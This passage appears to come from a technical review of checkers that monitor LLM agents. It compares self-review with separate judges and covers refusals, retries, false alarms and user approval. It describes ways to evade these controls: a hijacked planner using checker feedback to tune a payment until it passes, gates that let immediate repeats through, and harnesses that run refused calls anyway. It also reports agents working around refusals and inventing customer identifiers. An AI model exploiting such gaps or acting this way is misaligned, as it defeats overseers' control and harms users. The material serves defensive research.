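A checker misses a bad action when it shares the mistake that led the planner to propose it. Making the checker ten times better at catching other bad actions helps a lot if it shares none of the planner's mistakes, but hardly at all if it shares half of them. Adding a second checker has the same limit. Two checkers that each independently miss 10% of the other bad actions together miss only 1% of them, but if both share the planner's mistake in half the cases, they still let through an average of 10.1 out of 20 bad actions.

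These numbers are only illustrative. The agreement rates from Kim and colleagues can't replace s, because they count only questions that both models got wrong, whereas s is a share of all the planner's mistakes. To measure s, an operator would have to collect bad actions that the agent actually proposed and count how many the checker approved. A test with planted errors could give a miss rate of 10% for a checker that misses 55% of the agent's own bad actions.

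### Degrees of independence

Developers can separate the reviewer from the planner to different degrees. The table compares four arrangements on the three weaknesses of self-review.

| Reviewer | Misleading text | Favouring its own action | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Remains | Remains | Remain |
| Same model, new conversation | Gone only if the developer leaves the text out | Mostly gone | Remain |
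| Different model, new conversation | Gone only if the developer leaves the text out | Mostly gone | Partly remain |
| Code | Cannot change the rules, but can supply false values | Gone | Gone, unless a model wrote the rules |

A different model that reads the whole conversation, including the fake notice, may be a less independent reviewer than the model that wrote the plan, if that model is given carefully chosen inputs.

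Code is not biased toward the planner's proposal and cannot follow an instruction in an email. But a model may have written the rules that the code applies. Sapien uses the same model to plan and to write rules, although the model normally sees only trusted text when it writes rules. If the model misunderstands a request, the plan and the rules may contain the same mistake, and the code will then enforce it.

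### How much a new conversation recovers

Reviewing GPT-5's patches in a new conversation was a small change, but it raised the AUROC substantially, back to 0.99. PolicyGuard's gains on the airline tasks also suggest that a separate call helps, since its judge was the agent's own model, called separately.

Other evidence is weaker. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in a total of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had the same model review them under different conditions. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its complaints that were justified.

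| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, without the earlier conversation | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Separate reviewer with the context of the work | 23.8% |
| Same session, repeated review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the new session and the repeated review is statistically significant. Song's first version also claimed an advantage over a single review in the same session, but that advantage came from the first of three runs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) adds that the reviewer in the new session also lacked the original request. That makes it hard to attribute any difference to the new session alone.

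A separate question may also help because models sometimes recognise a harm and cause it anyway. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in which no single page reveals a danger. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. Her client record says she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, while the session's page says the hot tub is at 40 °C. The agent has to combine the two facts before it confirms the booking.

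General-purpose models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba carried out the harmful action in 71% to 92% of runs without reasoning and 18% to 52% of runs with it. But when the researchers showed one of DeepSeek's models a simplified set of the same pages and asked only whether it was safe to proceed, its answers separated the harmful tasks from harmless versions well, scoring 0.88 to 0.92 on a scale where 0 means no separation. In 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, another DeepSeek version noted the conflict in its reasoning before it confirmed the action. A harness that asked the safety question separately and treated a "no" as a refusal could have stopped many of these actions, even with the same model as judge.

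The gap was much smaller in models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. In three of the five configurations tested, this was partly because the agent also left many harmless tasks unfinished. The results also do not show that a new conversation would protect against an attacker, because every page in these tasks was truthful.

### Where self-review helps

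Self-review is most useful when the model has the relevant facts and has overlooked one of them. If the Brightwater agent is about to email Alice without attaching the receipt, prompting it to compare the email with the request may be enough for it to notice the omission. Tsui's result with "Wait" suggests that such a prompt can make a model use knowledge it already has. In Song's test, one review in the same session did almost as well as one in a new session.

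Repeating the review is a poor way to strengthen it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that in an earlier experiment, a second round of review lowered overall performance and increased false positives by 62%. For an agent reviewing its own plan, these would be false alarms about the plan.

An operator can also limit the damage from a biased self-review by letting it refuse actions but not approve them. If the model objects to its own payment, the harness holds the money. Otherwise, the payment still has to pass the other checks, such as code that compares the account number with the one on Brightwater's invoice. The self-review may then catch a few extra mistakes, and if the model wrongly approves its own payment, the code can still stop it.

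## What happens after a refusal

A refusal stops a bad action but leaves the task unfinished. When a checker refuses the $480 payment to the account in the fake notice, Brightwater's invoice is still unpaid and Alice still has no receipt. The system can then end the run, explain the refusal to the planner so that it can try again, suggest a permitted next step, or ask the user.

### Stop, retry, redirect or ask

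Ending the run after a refusal prevents a hijacked agent from trying again. It also turns every false alarm into a failed task, and it can leave a job half done. For example, if the checker wrongly stops the agent from emailing the receipt to Alice after the payment has gone through, someone has to notice that the receipt is missing.

If the checker returns a reason, as Sapien and PolicyGuard do, an uncompromised planner can correct a mistake such as a wrong account number. But a hijacked planner can use the same message to adjust a payment until it passes. *StepGuard* (2026), a trained judge of tool calls, gives the planner feedback but not its internal reasoning. This makes evasion harder, but it may also leave an uncompromised planner without the information it needs to fix its mistake.

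Some agents try to get around a refusal even when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which a model judge approves or refuses actions in place of the user. After a refusal, the planner receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. Because the planner may ignore this instruction, the harness also stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. It then consults the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

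Other systems set similar limits. *Auto-review* tells OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a call that still breaks a rule after the last retry stays blocked. The system then alerts a person and sends them the full history with the checker's feedback.

If the checker suggests a next step, the planner doesn't have to work out an alternative. For Brightwater, the checker could suggest using the account number on the invoice from the company's usual address. The checker then needs the right procedure, because a cooperative planner will also follow a wrong suggestion. Asking the user can supply facts that neither the checker nor the planner has, but users may approve requests without reading them.

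### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents continue after a refusal. It compared three designs in 2,970 simulated customer-service conversations on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One design had no checker. The other two split the work into planning, acting and checking, with the same model doing all three, and one of these also gave the checker the company's policy.

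The researchers counted a task as safely completed only if the agent reached the right result without breaking a rule. For example, it had to verify the customer's identity and could not invent an account number.

| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed, checker with policy | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, checker with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
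| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checkers refused up to 94% of the forbidden calls that agents proposed, yet safe completion stayed below 5% in most settings. The agents did no better without a checker, so the checkers did not cause these low rates.

Recovery, the share of runs that completed the task after an intervention, ranged from 21% in airline tasks to near zero in the shop. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B comes from only three safety refusals. The 21% is close to the agents' usual success rate. Across all runs with a checker, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the only problem was a refusal, and 7.7% when there was both a refusal and a tool error. These completions include some that broke the rules.

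The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the design without one. For GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks, the average rose from 32,500 to 90,100 tokens per conversation with the policy checker. Some of this increase comes from a separate planning step that the design without a checker lacked.

### When the harness gives in

The harness in this experiment allowed three attempts per turn. If the checker refused all three, the harness ran the last one anyway so that the conversation could continue. An agent that proposed the same forbidden refund three times would add three interceptions to the count and still issue the refund. The 94% therefore measures how often the checker recognised a forbidden call, not how often it prevented one. The unsafe completions can also include actions that the checker had refused.

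This default changed the results very little. It took effect in 28 of the 1,980 runs with a checker, and only one of those 28 completed its task. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if the harness had ended those 28 runs, one success rate fell by the equivalent of one run and the others did not change.

The unsafe completions more likely occurred because the checker had instructions to approve every tool that searches for data. Invented identifiers made up more than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop. In one run without a checker, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with postcode 12345, and the shop's software accepted it. A checker with those instructions would probably have allowed the lookup too. Sah and colleagues suggest having code reject any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session.

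The default would matter much more with an attacker, because a hijacked agent could repeat a payment until it went through. The study did not test this. It also used only small models, and a checker that shares the planner's model may share its mistakes, so the results may not apply to stronger agents with separate checkers.

### PolicyGuide

A refusal can come too late if the agent skipped a step earlier in the conversation. This is common in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent mostly tells customers what to change on their own phones. It can give the wrong instructions without making any tool call for a checker to refuse. The team behind PolicyGuard, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, therefore built a checker that follows the whole procedure:

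1. Before deployment, a model turns the company's policy into a graph of steps and states the condition that completes each one. Code checks the graph for faults such as steps that no path reaches.
2. Before the agent answers each customer message, a model judge reads the conversation and lists the customer's open requests.
3. For each request, the judge starts at the last recorded step and moves forward until it finds an unmet condition. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, while the customer's own messages are enough to establish choices and consent.
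4. The judge tells the agent what to do next, and code records the position in the graph.
5. If the agent proposes a change that the graph does not yet permit, code blocks the call and runs the judge again.

The table shows the share of tasks that the agent passed in all four attempts, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and judge.

| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
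| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's lead over PolicyGuard is statistically significant only in telecom. This is partly because 27 of the 50 requirements in the telecom policy depend on the outcome of an earlier step, compared with two of 43 in the airline policy and one of 28 in the shop policy.

The graph and the judge worked much better together than separately. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent passed 25.0% without help, 32.5% with the graph in its own instructions, and 35.0% with a judge that had only the original policy. With both the graph and the judge, it passed 67.5%.

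The agent sometimes reached the right result without following the procedure. In 160 telecom runs with PolicyGuide, it reached the right result 142 times but followed every required step in only 90 of those runs. Without a checker, it did so in 28. In ten of the 18 failed runs, PolicyGuide's judge gave bad advice, sending the customer to a human although the policy permitted a repair.

Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker whose refusals are binding can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if it checks every point where the agent could first depart from that procedure, before the action takes effect. A checker that runs only on changes to the database, for example, misses a wrong instruction to a customer. PolicyGuide can also miss departures, because the agent may act several times between customer messages.

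The guarantee also requires refusals to be binding, and PolicyGuide's are not. After PolicyGuide blocks one forbidden change, its gate switches off until the next customer message. In a stress test on 13 saved conversations, it blocked every first attempt and let every immediate repeat through. The results therefore show how much guidance helps a cooperative agent but provide little evidence about a hijacked one. Guidance is also slow and fairly expensive. Conversations took 5.5 to 5.8 times as long, and the judge cost $0.34 to $0.56 per task.

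### How false alarms add up

A checker that seldom makes mistakes can still interrupt many long tasks. Let f be the chance that it wrongly refuses a legitimate call, and n the number of legitimate calls it checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A checker with a 1% false-alarm rate interrupts about a third of tasks that make 40 calls each (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). Many of those calls only read data. If six of the 40 change something and the checker examines only those six, it interrupts about 6% of tasks.

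| False-alarm rate per call | All 40 calls checked | Only the six changes checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.4% | 14.8% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 33.1% | 5.9% |
| 8.5% | 97.1% | 41.3% |

The 0.4% and 8.5% rates come from Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic tested on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. A fast first judge, told to block when in doubt, wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls. A second judge reasons about the flagged calls, which reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. But the second judge also let more dangerous calls through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Auto mode skips the check for tools that only read and for edits to files within the project.

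Restricting checks may help less than the table suggests, because the calls still checked are often the hardest to judge. Of the 307 false alarms that *StepGuard* produced in tests, 43.6% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools. Leaving reads unchecked is also risky, since an agent can open private records without changing them.

Few studies report false alarms per task. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) does, counting each task with at least one unnecessary refusal. One defence, MAGE, had false alarms in three of ten database tasks and two of ten terminal tasks. Two others had none in 50 tasks, but with so few tasks, a defence with a true rate of about 5% could still show no false alarms.

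The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If the agent can retry, it may lose only one step. *AgentGuard* (2026), a checker for coding agents, refused legitimate work in 58 of 300 runs. Even so, the share of runs in which the agent did all the feasible work without any abnormal behaviour rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

### When to ask the user

A user's approval is most valuable for actions that are hard to undo, affect other people or go beyond the request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that practitioners also care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar rule for the company's own coding agents, under which a separate agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has clearly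 authorised them. For the Brightwater request, the mailbox search needs no approval. An email to anyone besides Alice would need approval, and the payment needs it because the account number came from an email.

Approval helps only if users read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

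A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, then replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a user with money or data at risk.

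The content of the prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

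Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety. Still, a user who is asked to approve one Brightwater payment, and is shown the account number and where it came from, is more likely to notice a problem than one who has already approved 15 mailbox searches.

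When auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row, the user has to judge actions that the checker found suspicious. A user who approves prompts out of habit could allow actions that the checker blocked. The prompt should therefore show that the checker refused the action and why.

### Measuring autonomy

If approvals use up the user's attention, a good checker should need few of them. Kolluri and colleagues propose measuring autonomy, the share of consequential actions that an agent can complete without human approval while the security rules hold. In practice, they use two measures. One is the total number of approvals in the tasks that the agent completes. The other is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each:

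TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (number of tasks)

TCR stands for task completion rate. If the agent asks the user once, about Brightwater's account number, and then finishes the job, the task counts towards TCR@1 but not TCR@0. TCR is harder to game than the total number of approvals, which an agent can reduce by completing fewer tasks.

The measures also allow a fairer comparison between checked and unchecked agents. Earlier studies often compared a checked agent that could not ask for approval with an unchecked agent that never had to. If the unchecked agent must ask before every consequential action, as many products require, it completes far less without help. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, such an agent had a TCR@0 of 24.3%, compared with 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. With the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA and FIDES completed similar shares of the tasks when approvals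 were unlimited (73.2% and 75.7%), but PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The tasks suit PRUDENTIA because the agent only has to comment on or upvote a post, and never needs to read untrusted text to choose its next step.

These figures cover only security, so they leave out mistakes an agent makes with trusted data. The measures also assume that users approve every legitimate action and stop every attack. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing users fewer prompts would not be enough to make that assumption safe.
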